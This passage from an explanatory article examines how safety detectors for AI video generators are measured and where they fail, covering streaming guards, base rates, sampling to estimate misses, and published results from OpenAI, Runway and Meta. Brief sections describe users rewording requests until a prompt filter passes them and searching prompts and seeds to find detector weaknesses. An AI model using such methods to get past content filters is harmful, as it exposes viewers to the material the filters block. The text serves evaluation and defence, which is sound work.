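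Repeated attempts also make the guard less effective. When the team allowed four tries at each unsafe prompt, the total exposure per prompt rose from 2.53 frames to 8.28 with the guard, and from 0.91 to 2.34 with the full check. With the guard, 34% of the prompts eventually produced a stream that ran to the end, though this includes streams that finished because they contained nothing harmful. Limiting retries would help, and McDowell writes that Runway automatically suspends users who repeatedly break its rules.

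### Steering the stream instead of stopping it

Stopping a stream also discards any harmless video that would have followed, so Cao and colleagues tried to let it continue. When the small model flagged a piece, they went back to the previous piece and generated the flagged one again, this time pushing the hidden state away from the direction associated with harm.

The small model's average score for these pieces fell from 9.26 to −5.21, and 88.3% of the 359 interventions brought the score back under the threshold. But exposure fell only from 46.25 frames to 40.74, because the intervention changed the small model's inputs without removing much of the harm from the picture. Replacing the unsafe request with a safe one worked a little better, at 36.51 frames, but was still far worse than stopping. Since the score can fall while most of the harm remains visible, there is good reason to keep a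 second stage that checks the decoded frames.

### Longer streams and other generators

The team also tested streams of 21 pieces, or 249 frames. Exposure was 134.01 frames with no defence and 116.49 with random checks. The guard reduced exposure to 8.78 frames while checking 6.7 frames per harmless stream. With a looser threshold, it checked 19.7 frames per harmless stream and exposure fell to 3.76. The full check reduced exposure to 2.09 frames but read 243.9 frames. A checking budget that is ample for five seconds of video is barely enough for fifteen, so a service with open-ended sessions would need to set its budget per minute instead of per stream.

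The small model worked on two other generators without retraining. On LongLive, a separate streaming system, the guard left 2.40 harmful frames out of 50.99 with its original threshold. Choosing a new threshold on LongLive's own streams left 4.23, and retraining the small model left 3.57, so neither adjustment helped.

All of these generators build on the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 model, so their hidden states have the same format and probably similar contents. A generator with a different design would at least need a newly trained small model, and nobody has shown that the method would work as well with such a generator.

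### Runway's live checks

McDowell said in September 2026 that Runway had designed and tested a system for checking streams from forthcoming real-time models. It screens the user's input before generation. While the video plays, it sends frames to a classifier and halts the stream if the classifier finds prohibited content. It then checks the full video before the user can download or share it.

Runway's live check runs while the viewer is watching, so even a perfect classifier would let viewers see some harmful frames. McDowell gives the average review time as under half a second, or fewer than 12 frames at the 24 frames per second given in Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026). Cao and colleagues' guard instead holds back a suspicious piece of video until the video language model has checked it.

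That figure measures average speed, so some reviews may take longer. It also holds only if the classifier recognises the harm in the first frame that shows it. If the classifier misses that frame, the viewer keeps watching until the classifier recognises a later one. If each frame passes on its own, as with the person stepping over the railing, the final check may be the only one that catches the sequence. The user has seen it by then, but the check can still prevent the video from spreading.

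Runway has published little about how well the system works. McDowell reports that in testing, the input check blocked the most problematic content, but borderline inputs sometimes produced "glimpses of prohibited content", such as bare nipples, before the stream stopped. The post doesn't give a miss rate, a false alarm rate or the number of harmful frames viewers saw, so nobody outside the company can compare its system with Cao and colleagues' guard.

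Zentropi, which developed the classifier Runway uses, has no public results for images either. The classifier, CoPE-B, takes a written policy as input and outputs yes or no. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, which makes it fast. *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, Zentropi's documentation for the version that processes images and video, reports scores only for text and describes image classification as working but not yet covered by a public benchmark.

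On text, the model detected 98% of sexual passages but only 56% of violent ones. Its results on pictures could be better or worse. Zentropi advises against using the model for high-stakes moderation decisions without human review. It is debatable whether halting a stream is high-stakes, but no human reviewer could step in within half a second.

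## Setting the threshold and measuring what the detector misses

How many of a detector's flags are right depends on the share of clips that are unsafe, as well as on the detector's recall and true negative rate. In Pang and colleagues' tests of LVD, their detector for unfinished videos, half of the clips were unsafe. On VideoCrafter, with 20 steps and λ = 0.6, LVD's recall was 0.94 and its true negative rate was 0.87, so about 88% of its flags were right.

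### When unsafe clips are rare

Suppose a service generates 100,000 clips a day, 1% of them are unsafe, and the detector performs exactly as it did in the test:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clips | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Harmless clips | 12,870 | 86,130 | 99,000 |

Only 940 of the 13,810 flags (6.8%) are correct. False alarms far outnumber correct flags because there are now 99 harmless clips for every unsafe one, not because the detector has become worse.

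Let b be the base rate (the share of all clips that are unsafe), R the recall and F the false alarm rate. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is then

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

| Base rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

At a base rate of 1%, this detector is 87% accurate, compared with 99% for a program that passed every clip.

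The unanimous rule (λ = 1) had a recall of 0.66 and a true negative rate of 1.00. On the same 100,000 clips, it would miss 340 unsafe ones instead of 60. It would flag almost none of the harmless clips, but that could still mean hundreds of false alarms, because Pang and colleagues tested it on only about 307 harmless clips. With one false alarm among those, the true negative rate would still round to 1.00, and the same false alarm rate would produce about 320 false alarms on this service.

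YouTube gives some idea of how low a real base rate can be. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* estimates that 0.08% to 0.09% of views in the last quarter of 2024 were of videos that broke the rules, compared with 0.63% to 0.72% in late 2017. A video generator's base rate could be much higher, since YouTube's figure excludes spam and counts views on a site that already removes violations. But even ten times YouTube's rate would be slightly below the 1% used here.

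### What a miss costs

Choosing between the two rules means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent a miss. Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. The lenient rule costs 60M + 12,870A per day, and the unanimous rule costs about 340M. The lenient rule is therefore better if

280M > 12,870A

or if a miss is more than about 46 times as bad as a false alarm. The break-even point also depends on the base rate. It would be about 4 if 10% of clips were unsafe and about 460 if only 0.1% were. Two services could agree completely about the costs and still need different thresholds.

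Any threshold implies a number for the harm from a video of a stabbing, even though few operators would want to name one. Working out that number is a good way to check whether the threshold is reasonable.

If the detector gave the true probability q that a clip is unsafe, the best rule would be to flag the clip whenever

q > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 46 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth flagging any clip with more than about a 2% chance of being unsafe. A detector's score usually isn't this probability, especially if half of its training clips were unsafe. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance on such a training set, or odds of 9 to 1. On a service with 99 harmless clips for every unsafe one, the odds fall to 9 to 99, or a chance of only 8.3%.

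How much trouble a false alarm causes depends on what happens to flagged clips. Blocking 12,870 harmless clips a day would anger users. Sending all 13,810 flagged clips to human reviewers would take 115 hours of review a day at 30 seconds each. Sending them to a slower, more accurate model might cause very little trouble, which is why the two-stage guard for streamed video could use such a low threshold.

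Misses and false alarms also do more harm in some categories than in others. Missing a fake nude of a real person is much worse than missing a slightly frightening monster, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms when detecting fake nudes.

With separate thresholds, false alarms accumulate across categories just as they do across frames. Five category detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless clips would together flag between 1% and 5%. Cao and colleagues met this problem with the automatic labeller in their streaming tests, which combines five signals. They converted each signal's score into the share of harmless pieces that scored at least as high, then loosened one shared cut-off until the five signals together flagged 1% of harmless pieces. Dividing the 1% evenly among the signals had weakened the strongest one most. The shared cut-off gives every kind of false alarm equal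 weight, so an operator who cares more about one category would need to adjust it.

### Recall for each category

Overall recall mostly reflects the most common kind of unsafe clip. Suppose 900 of the service's 1,000 unsafe clips are pornographic and 100 show dangerous sequences of actions. A detector that catches 98% of the pornographic clips and 30% of the dangerous sequences has an overall recall of 91%, even though it misses most of the dangerous sequences.

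In Cao and colleagues' main test, a video language model checked every piece of each stream. Among streams whose prompts were unsafe from the start, it stopped 98% of those asking for pornography but only 47% of those asking for a harmful sequence of actions. These percentages aren't quite recall, because some unsafe prompts produced harmless video. The automatic labeller found harm in only 292 of the 374 streams made from unsafe prompts. Measuring recall therefore requires labelling the clips rather than assuming that every unsafe prompt produced an unsafe clip.

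Each category also needs enough examples. Pang and colleagues' split would leave about 8 political clips from MagicTime for testing, and a detector might catch all 8 by luck. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches n clips out of n is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Unsafe clips tested, all caught | True miss rate could be as high as |
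|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A detector that catches all 8 political clips in a test could still miss almost a third of political clips in use. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 clips with no misses, or 93 with one. These figures assume that the test clips are a random sample of the political clips the detector will check. Fifty-nine clips of the same politician would be weak evidence of the miss rate for other politicians.

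Small samples also make false alarm rates uncertain. Cao and colleagues' guard interrupted 1 of 225 harmless streams, or 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08% to 2.47%. At the rates in that interval, 99,000 harmless clips would produce between about 80 and about 2,400 false alarms.

### Finding misses among the clips that passed

Once a detector is in use, its false alarms are fairly easy to find because users complain about them and reviewers see them. The unsafe clips it misses are harder to find because nobody normally reviews clips that passed, and user reports help only a little. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures what its users see. They note that people under-report many harms and that some users don't report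 content they were looking for. Under-reporting must be worse for a video generator, where the first viewer of an unsafe clip is often the person who asked for it.

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the clips the detector passed. In the example, it passed 86,190 clips, of which only 60 are unsafe. A plain random sample of 1,419 passed clips would contain about one unsafe clip on average, and none 37% of the time.

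Sampling more heavily where misses are likely gives a better estimate for the same amount of work. Suppose 6,190 of the passed clips scored just below the threshold and contain 45 of the misses, while the other 80,000 contain the remaining 15. The operator doesn't know this, but labels one in ten of the first group and one in a hundred of the second:

| Group | Passed clips | Labelled | Unsafe clips found | Each one counts as | Estimated misses |
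|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 6,190 | 619 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Lower scores | 80,000 | 800 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 86,190 | 1,419 | 4 | | 40 |

Each unsafe clip found counts as one divided by its chance of selection, so the general formula is

estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

where pᵢ is clip i's chance of selection, and yᵢ is 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if not. Without this weighting, an operator would see 4 unsafe clips in 1,419 and conclude that the detector had missed about 243.

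The estimate of 40 misses is below the true number of 60, but the method would average 60 over many samples. Its typical error is about 43 misses, compared with 60 for a plain random sample of the same size. To calculate recall, the operator also needs the number of unsafe clips the detector caught, which comes from reviewing the flagged clips or a sample of them. With 940 caught and an estimated 40 missed, the estimated recall is 96%, compared with a true recall of 94%.

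The zero in the second row is the weakest part of this estimate. Finding no unsafe clips in a sample of 800 is still consistent with a miss rate of 0.37%, or about 300 misses among 80,000 clips, which would lower recall to about 73%. Ruling out more than 60 misses in that group would require labelling about 4,000 clips and finding none unsafe.

YouTube works on roughly this scale. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, describes how YouTube sorts views into four bands by the video's risk score, plus a fifth group for videos without a score. Reviewers check random views from each group, and YouTube weights the results by group size. Each day it moves some of the sampling to the groups where data from the past 90 days suggest it would reduce the error most.

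Barnett modelled a day on which reviewers check 4,000 views and 0.2% of all views break the rules. The typical error in the estimated rate was 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a plain random sample. One day's estimate is still rough, because an error of 0.054 points is more than a quarter of the rate being measured. Averaging over three months reduces YouTube's margin of error to about 0.01 percentage points. Barnett didn't evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human reviews.

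Pinterest weights its sampling by each item's views multiplied by its risk score. At the same labelling cost, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Every item has at least a small chance of selection, because the weighting can't account for items that could never be selected.

Relying too much on the risk score can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the original score. With such extreme sampling, low-scoring violations rarely enter the sample, and when one does, its large weight distorts the estimate.

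#### Misses far below the threshold

Oversampling just below the threshold helps with clips that the detector scored as borderline, but not with clips that its design causes it to misjudge. Cao, Guo and colleagues studied clips that are harmful only as a sequence, and they show three that got past their frame checker. The highest frame scores in these clips ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, well below the threshold of 0.45. An operator who looked only at clips scoring between 0.40 and 0.45 would find none of them.

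A second detector of a different kind can help estimate how much the first one misses. An operator whose detector checks individual frames could run a video language model on a random share of the passed clips and have people label a larger fraction of those it scores as suspicious. The scores would only affect which clips people label, so the model's mistakes would make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

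The people labelling the sample shouldn't know what the detector decided, because someone who expects a clip to be harmless is more likely to overlook a brief problem. The batch should also include some flagged clips, because labellers would soon guess the detector's decisions if every clip had passed.

### When the labellers make mistakes

The people and models that label the sample also mistake some harmless clips for unsafe ones. When real misses are rare, these errors can make the detector's recall look much lower than it is. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless clips unsafe. Among the 86,130 harmless clips that passed, this would add about 431 false misses to the 60 real ones, and the detector's recall would appear to be 66% instead of 94%.

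Dobi and colleagues give the general relation. If the labeller's recall is r and its false alarm rate is f, then

measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

which an operator can solve for the true share:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

This correction works well only if the operator knows f precisely. Here, an error of 0.1 percentage points in f would change the estimate by about 86 misses, which is more than the real number of misses. It is safer to have several experienced reviewers recheck every clip labelled unsafe. A sample of 1,419 would contain only about eleven of these, so the recheck adds little work. However, it won't recover unsafe clips that the first reviewer labelled safe.

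Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labelling, which costs about 95% less than human review. People check a random subsample, and experts re-examine the most influential positives when the measured rate jumps. The company also keeps the labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. Without that separation, a detector would be checking clips it had already passed and would find very few misses.

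#### Checking automatic labels against people

To check their automatic labeller, Cao and colleagues had 50 people judge 790 of the short pieces that make up the streams. The sample contained every piece of 70 streams, 150 other pieces that the labeller had called harmful, and 150 that it had called harmless. At least three people rated each piece as safe, arguable or harmful from six stills, without seeing the prompt or the automatic labels. The team used the majority answer for each piece and weighted the results to represent all the pieces.

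| | Precision of the automatic labels | Recall of the automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arguable pieces count as harmful | 96.1% | 82.8% |
| Arguable pieces count as safe | 81.4% | 87.1% |

The labeller missed about one in six pieces that were harmful by the broader definition, so a test against its labels can't establish a detector's exact recall. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the harmful pieces that the labeller found. Its true recall could be anywhere from 79%, if it catches none of the pieces the labeller missed, to 96%, if it catches all of them. A detector related to the labeller would probably be nearer the bottom of that range.

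The human labels are imperfect too. The reviewers agreed well with each other (Fleiss' kappa was 0.864), but each saw six stills covering less than a second. Someone whose climb over a railing spans several pieces might look harmless in each one.

#### What a different labeller changes

Cao and colleagues also had SafeWatch label all 4,193 pieces. It flagged 22.0% of them as harmful, while the automatic labeller flagged 38.1%. The two agreed on 82.8% of pieces, but two labellers flagging those shares at random would agree on 57%. They placed the start of the harm in the same piece in only about two thirds of streams. When the team lowered SafeWatch's threshold until it flagged harmless pieces as often as the automatic labeller did, agreement rose to 87.0%. A difference in strictness therefore explained some of the disagreement, but much of it remained.

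The audit suggests that SafeWatch's usual threshold was too lenient for this purpose. The precision and recall figures imply that people would call between 36% and 44% of pieces harmful, depending on how they treat the arguable ones. SafeWatch flagged only 22.0%, so it could have found at most about 60% of the harmful pieces, and perhaps only half.

The next table sets the exposure figures from the previous section beside those based on human labels:

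| Who labelled the streams | No defence | Random checks | Guard | Reduction from random checks to guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labeller | 46.25 | 37.20 | 2.35 | 94% |
| SafeWatch, usual threshold | 28.84 | 21.92 | 0.66 | 97% |
| SafeWatch, lowered threshold | 61.29 | 52.70 | 9.85 | 81% |
| People (70 streams) | 48.6 | 39.1 | 3.1 | 92% |

The guard's exposure varies by a factor of 15 across labellers, but the guard beats random checks with all of them. A stricter labeller raises all the numbers in a row together, so large differences between methods remain. Two methods with similar scores could easily change rank under a different labeller, especially if one of them uses the same model as the labeller.

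Changing the rules can also change the measured rate of violations, even if the videos stay the same. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that a stricter gambling policy in early 2025 slightly raised this rate on YouTube.

### Why one clip per prompt isn't enough

A number called the seed determines the random noise that a generator starts from, so the same prompt can give a harmful clip with one seed and a harmless clip with another. Cao, Guo and colleagues compared two seeds for each prompt and found that for 32% of prompts, only one of the two clips was both harmful and missed by the frame checker.

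A test with one clip per prompt can therefore miss a serious weakness. If a prompt produces a harmful clip that gets past the detector one time in eight, a single attempt will probably not reveal it, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires 23 attempts. However, four clips from each of 52 prompts give less information than 208 clips from different prompts, because clips from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Confidence intervals should treat the prompt as the unit.

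Researchers searching for prompts that expose a detector's weaknesses can overstate their success rate if they score each prompt on the same seeds they used to select it. Cao, Guo and colleagues tried up to 13 versions of each prompt and kept the best. On the clips used to select them, 46.7% of the chosen prompts succeeded. On clips generated with four new seeds, the success rate was 7.5% per clip.

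Most of the winners had been lucky. If each of 13 versions has a 7.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, even if none is better than the others.

But the drop from 46.7% to 7.5% probably exaggerates the effect. The first figure came from an early run on 60 prompts, and the second from a later run on 123 prompts with a revised search. The rate for the original, unsearched prompts also fell between the two runs, from 11.7% to 5.3%, even though they hadn't been selected for lucky results. Even so, the search had no statistically significant advantage over the original prompts on the new seeds.

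Anyone testing a detector should also avoid reporting results on seeds they already used to choose prompts, adjust a threshold or pick the best version of a model. A company that collects clips its detector missed, retrains the detector on them and then tests it on the same clips will learn very little about how it performs on new clips.

### Combining detectors

Adding a second detector can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose a service runs two detectors that each have a recall of 0.94 and a true negative rate of 0.87, and that make their mistakes independently:

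| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 60 | 12,870 |
| Flag if either detector flags | 4 | 24,067 |
| Flag only if both flag | 116 | 1,673 |

If either detector can block a clip, an unsafe clip gets through only when both miss it, so the miss rates multiply, giving 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. If both must flag a clip to block it, the false alarm rates multiply instead, and misses nearly double compared with a single detector.

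Pang and colleagues combined LVD with a detector for finished clips. On MagicTime, adding the second detector to LVD's three-step check raised the true negative rate from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowered recall from 0.91 to 0.90. At a base rate of 1%, the service would miss about 10 more unsafe clips a day and avoid about 4,950 false alarms. Most operators would probably accept that trade-off.

Two detectors' miss rates can be multiplied only if an unsafe clip that gets past one is no more likely than other unsafe clips to get past the other. OpenAI's figures for its image generator come close to meeting this condition. Multiplying the miss rates of its prompt check and image check predicts that 2.9% of rule-breaking images would get past both in standard mode and 12.1% in thinking mode. The actual figures were 3.9% and 12.5%. The checks mostly make different mistakes, which isn't surprising because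 one analyzes text and the other analyzes images.

Two similar detectors can miss the same clips, so multiplying their miss rates can underestimate how many unsafe clips get past both. Suppose that 10% of unsafe clips are harmful only because of the order of events, so no frame checker can catch them, and that each of two frame checkers independently misses 10% of the rest. Each therefore misses 19% of unsafe clips. Multiplying the two rates gives 3.6%, but 10.9% of unsafe clips actually get past both. Ten such checkers used together would still miss at least 10%.

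This probably helps explain why the stronger model Cao, Guo and colleagues tried on single frames flagged only 7 of the 29 harmful sequences that their frame checker had missed. The poorly worded question may also have contributed.

Users can also make the detectors' misses overlap by rewording a request until the prompt filter accepts it. The filter's miss rate on that request is then 100%, so only the later checks can catch the video. An operator should therefore run all the detectors on the same labelled clips, including clips from reworded requests, and count how many unsafe clips all of them miss.

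## What video services disclose and what their filters have let through

A harmful clip can reach viewers for four reasons:

1. No detector was looking for that kind of harm.
2. The service's rules allowed the clip.
3. A detector checked the clip and passed it as safe.
4. Someone reported the clip or a program flagged it, and the service let it stand.

An unsafe clip that reaches the public is a false negative only if a detector wrongly passed it. A better detector wouldn't have helped in the other cases, but the public can't tell which clips these are because it sees the clips and not the detector's scores.

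### A 2024 test of four generators

Miao and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with 4,400 prompts. They took 2,325 from a collection of 1.67 million real users' prompts, had GPT-4 write 1,230, and created 845 with methods that search for wording likely to make a generator produce harmful videos. In their 2024 results, they combined the three kinds of sequence-based harm into one category, "temporal risk", which leaves 12 categories instead of 14.

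The team made four clips per prompt with each of four generators. They then gave GPT-4 one frame per second of each clip, along with the prompt and a definition of the harm, and it returned a score from 0 to 100, with anything above 50 counted as unsafe. Sixty volunteers also watched the full clips, and at least three judged each one.

GPT-4 and the volunteers mostly agreed (correlation 0.83 overall), but less so on disturbing content (0.60). In that category, the volunteers judged 97.8% of Pika's results unsafe, while GPT-4 judged 73.4% unsafe. Miao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 doesn't recognise what frightens people when there is no blood. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 was stricter than the volunteers on Open-Sora's disturbing clips.

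The table shows the volunteers' verdicts and which checks each generator had:

| Category | Pika (prompt check) | Gen2 (output check) | Stable Video Diffusion (both) | Open-Sora (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 30.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 49.8% |
| Violence | 65.6% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 95.2% |
| Gore | 91.1% | 4.0% | 24.3% | 61.8% |
| Political sensitivity | 14.3% | 67.2% | 49.6% | 24.5% |
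| Public figures | 96.4% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| Temporal risk | 90.6% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 59.0% | 40.9% | 46.8% | 52.1% |

Miao and colleagues report that the filters of Gen2 and Stable Video Diffusion stopped nearly every attempt to generate pornography. Pika, which checked only the prompt, stopped far fewer. Pika did better than the other services on political content because its prompt filter detected political keywords.

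However, these percentages are not miss rates, which would require knowing how many unsafe clips each generator made before filtering. An attempt could end safely because a filter blocked it, because the generator failed to follow the request, or because the developer had trained the generator to avoid such content. Open-Sora had no filter, yet it produced a smaller share of gory clips than Pika. Gen2's clips contained no blood, which Miao and colleagues attribute to its training. Three of the generators scored close to zero on temporal risk because they were too weak to depict the sequences.

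For many of the unsafe clips, the generator had no relevant detector. Open-Sora had no detector at all, none of the four generators had a specific check for misinformation, and only Stable Video Diffusion had even a limited check for public figures. It is harder to tell whether detectors missed the violent clips. Miao and colleagues' definition of violence covers any physical aggression, so the service's own rules may have allowed some of them.

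The test is now mainly of historical interest because Gen2 was an early Runway model, and the company has since released newer ones, including Gen-4.5. Miao and colleagues expected better generators to produce more unsafe content unless developers dealt with it, because a generator that can't follow harmful requests produces safe output even without safeguards.

### What OpenAI published about Sora 2

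OpenAI's test of Sora 2 avoided much of this problem, in which a weak or cautious generator makes a filter seem more effective than it is. The company collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to provoke harmful output, and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the generator, which lacked the usual training to avoid unsafe content. It graded the resulting videos and then ran its usual output checks on them.

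Subtracting OpenAI's recall and true negative rate for each category from 100% gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate:

| Category | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
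| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

Self-harm has the fewest misses and the most false alarms, as you would expect if OpenAI had set a stricter threshold there. In the two rows on sexual content, the filter made fewer errors of both kinds when the clip showed a real person, which a different threshold can't explain. Either the extra classifiers OpenAI used for real people worked well, or the test clips were easier.

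The hypothetical service in the previous section handles 100,000 clips a day, 1,000 of them unsafe. At the rates for violence and gore, it would miss 49 unsafe clips and wrongly flag 2,970 safe ones each day. Real users would probably make easier requests than OpenAI's testers did, so the true numbers could be lower.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures:

- OpenAI doesn't give the number of clips in each category. A miss rate of 0.30% could mean one miss in about 333 clips, in which case the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%.
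- OpenAI also used its testers' findings to adjust its filters and thresholds. It doesn't say whether it kept the test prompts separate, and if it didn't, the miss rates are too low.
- The figures cover only the output checks, not the prompt check.
- There is no row for child sexual abuse material, or for clips that are harmful only as a sequence.

The table also gives only one pair of rates per category, although OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to users it thought were under 18 and to videos in Sora's social feed. Those users presumably saw fewer unsafe clips and more wrongful blocks.

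OpenAI has since closed the service these figures describe. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the closure to wanting to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computers, not to a failure of the filter.

### Why the share of unsafe output isn't a miss rate

OpenAI has reported its newer results for still images in a different form. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* divides the results of each test into safe images, unsafe images that the system blocked, and unsafe images that it would have shown to the user. The miss rate is then

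miss rate = unsafe shown / (unsafe shown + unsafe blocked)

The last column below applies this formula to the results for violence and gore. Sunburst and Flare are two versions of the 2.5 generator:

| Generator | Safe | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, shown | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% | 10.5% |
| 2.5 Sunburst | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| 2.5 Flare | 85.9% | 12.2% | 1.93% | 13.7% |

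Unsafe images reached users at the same rate with Flare as with the older generator. The filter missed a larger fraction of Flare's unsafe images, but Flare produced fewer of them. A parent choosing a service would care how often unsafe images are shown, while an engineer choosing a filter needs the miss rate. A company that published only the first figure could have a rather poor filter without outsiders noticing.

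The miss rates are also rough, because the percentages could come from a test of as few as 467 images per generator, with only 3 unsafe images shown for Sunburst and 9 for each of the others. OpenAI designed its prompts to be difficult, as its *ChatGPT Images 2.0* acknowledges about an earlier test, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see unsafe images.

Runway, which still operates, has published much less. ConductAtlas, a policy tracker, records that the company uses human reviewers as well as automated checks. McDowell adds that Runway compares users' inputs with databases of known child sexual abuse material and runs a classifier meant to catch new material. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these descriptions because they don't include counts of unsafe clips caught and missed.

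### When the rules allow the clip

Companies disagree about what their detectors should catch. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, launched a video tool in 2025 with an optional "Spicy" mode for sexually suggestive clips, including partial nudity. A topless clip of an invented adult made in that mode is not a detector failure, because xAI allows it.

In January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexually explicit deepfakes, xAI limited Grok's image generation to paying users, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. Charging for access reduces the number of people who can make such pictures, but it doesn't help a detector tell a real person from an invented one.

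Runway has loosened its rules on violence. Its content policy banned gore, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Gore Content*. gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company said explicitly that users may make fictional violence of the kind found in mainstream films. Sword fights, gunfights and horror scenes are allowed. Graphic gore without context, non-consensual scenarios and anything that sexualises minors remain forbidden.

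There is a good case for this change, since a director planning a thriller can't rely on a tool that blocks some gunfights and allows others, and most people would not consider a sword fight harmful. gen-ai.news describes the new wording as closer to what Runway's systems already allowed. If so, some videos that counted as misses under the old wording now count as correct passes, without any improvement in Runway's detector.

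The new rule may be harder to automate, though. A frame showing a wound could come from a war film or from a clip made only to shock, and a frame checker would give it the same score either way. A detector needs at least the whole clip, and sometimes the user's explanation, to judge whether gore has "context".

Runway also lets users report both wrongful blocks and harmful clips that got through. The reports will probably cover wrongful blocks better than missed clips, since people seldom report a harmful clip they asked for.

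### What Facebook left online

Facebook's owner, Meta, hosts videos that people made with other companies' generators, so it usually has only the finished clip to check.

In September 2026, *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children* (Christian, 2026) described many Facebook accounts posting AI-generated videos of adults beating, burning and caging children. From a viewer's perspective, Meta missed these videos, but it is less clear whether its detector did. The detector may have classified them as safe, or Meta may not have been looking for this kind of violence.

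Meta's response suggests that the detector was not the main problem, because the company left accounts online after a journalist had reported them. According to Christian (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Facebook Videos of Graphic Child Abuse*, Meta defended some of the videos as acceptable. It removed one account, reinstated it, and removed it again after Christian asked why it was back. In October Christian sent Meta links to 19 more accounts. All were still online more than 24 hours later, and Meta had not replied.

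In a November case described in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), users reported AI-generated videos of coaches touching young athletes inappropriately, and Meta told them the content didn't violate its standards. Meta reversed that decision after Harrison Dupré followed up. This was clearly a failure of review, whether or not the detector had flagged the videos earlier.

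The coach videos would also be difficult for many detectors. The athletes wear leotards, so a program looking for nudity might find nothing. The harm depends on how old the athlete appears to be, who the adult is and where the adult's hands are, so a detector would need to judge relations between people.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reversed Meta's decision to leave up a reportedly AI-generated Instagram video impersonating a woman. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board ruled that Meta should remove a deepfake of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. The hate speech was presumably in what the politician appeared to say, so a detector that looked only at frames would probably have missed it.

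#### Advertisements that Meta had approved

Meta reviews ads before running them, so a harmful ad is stronger evidence of a failure than a harmful post. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 ads with such imagery on Facebook and Instagram that year. Most were made by using AI to alter a photograph of a child. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports that the ads had a combined reach of more than 29,000 people.

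Meta had already removed about half of the ads. It removed roughly 150 others within hours of hearing from the Tech Transparency Project, but dozens more ran in the following days. The first half would count as successes in a tally of removals, even though people had already seen some of those ads.

Meta had also recorded more than a hundred of the earlier removals as violations of its adult content rules, without mentioning children, and corrected those records after the investigation. A system can therefore remove an ad and still undercount the most serious category of harm, which would make any recall figure for that category unreliable.

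Some of the ads may have run even though Meta's automated systems flagged them. Several came from advertising agencies in China that are official Meta partners, and the Tech Transparency Project cites Reuters reporting that Meta doesn't immediately act when its systems flag these partners' ads. The investigators couldn't calculate a miss rate from the 300 ads because they couldn't count the ads that Meta had rejected before they ran.

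Lowering the threshold might catch more of this material, but Meta already has trouble with false alarms. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the company's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users often had to appeal to another AI. If the second model resembles the first, it may well repeat the mistake. A model that reviews reports of harmful videos may well repeat the detector's mistakes for the same reason, so a service that automates its reviews needs to check that the reviewer can overrule the detector when the detector is wrong.
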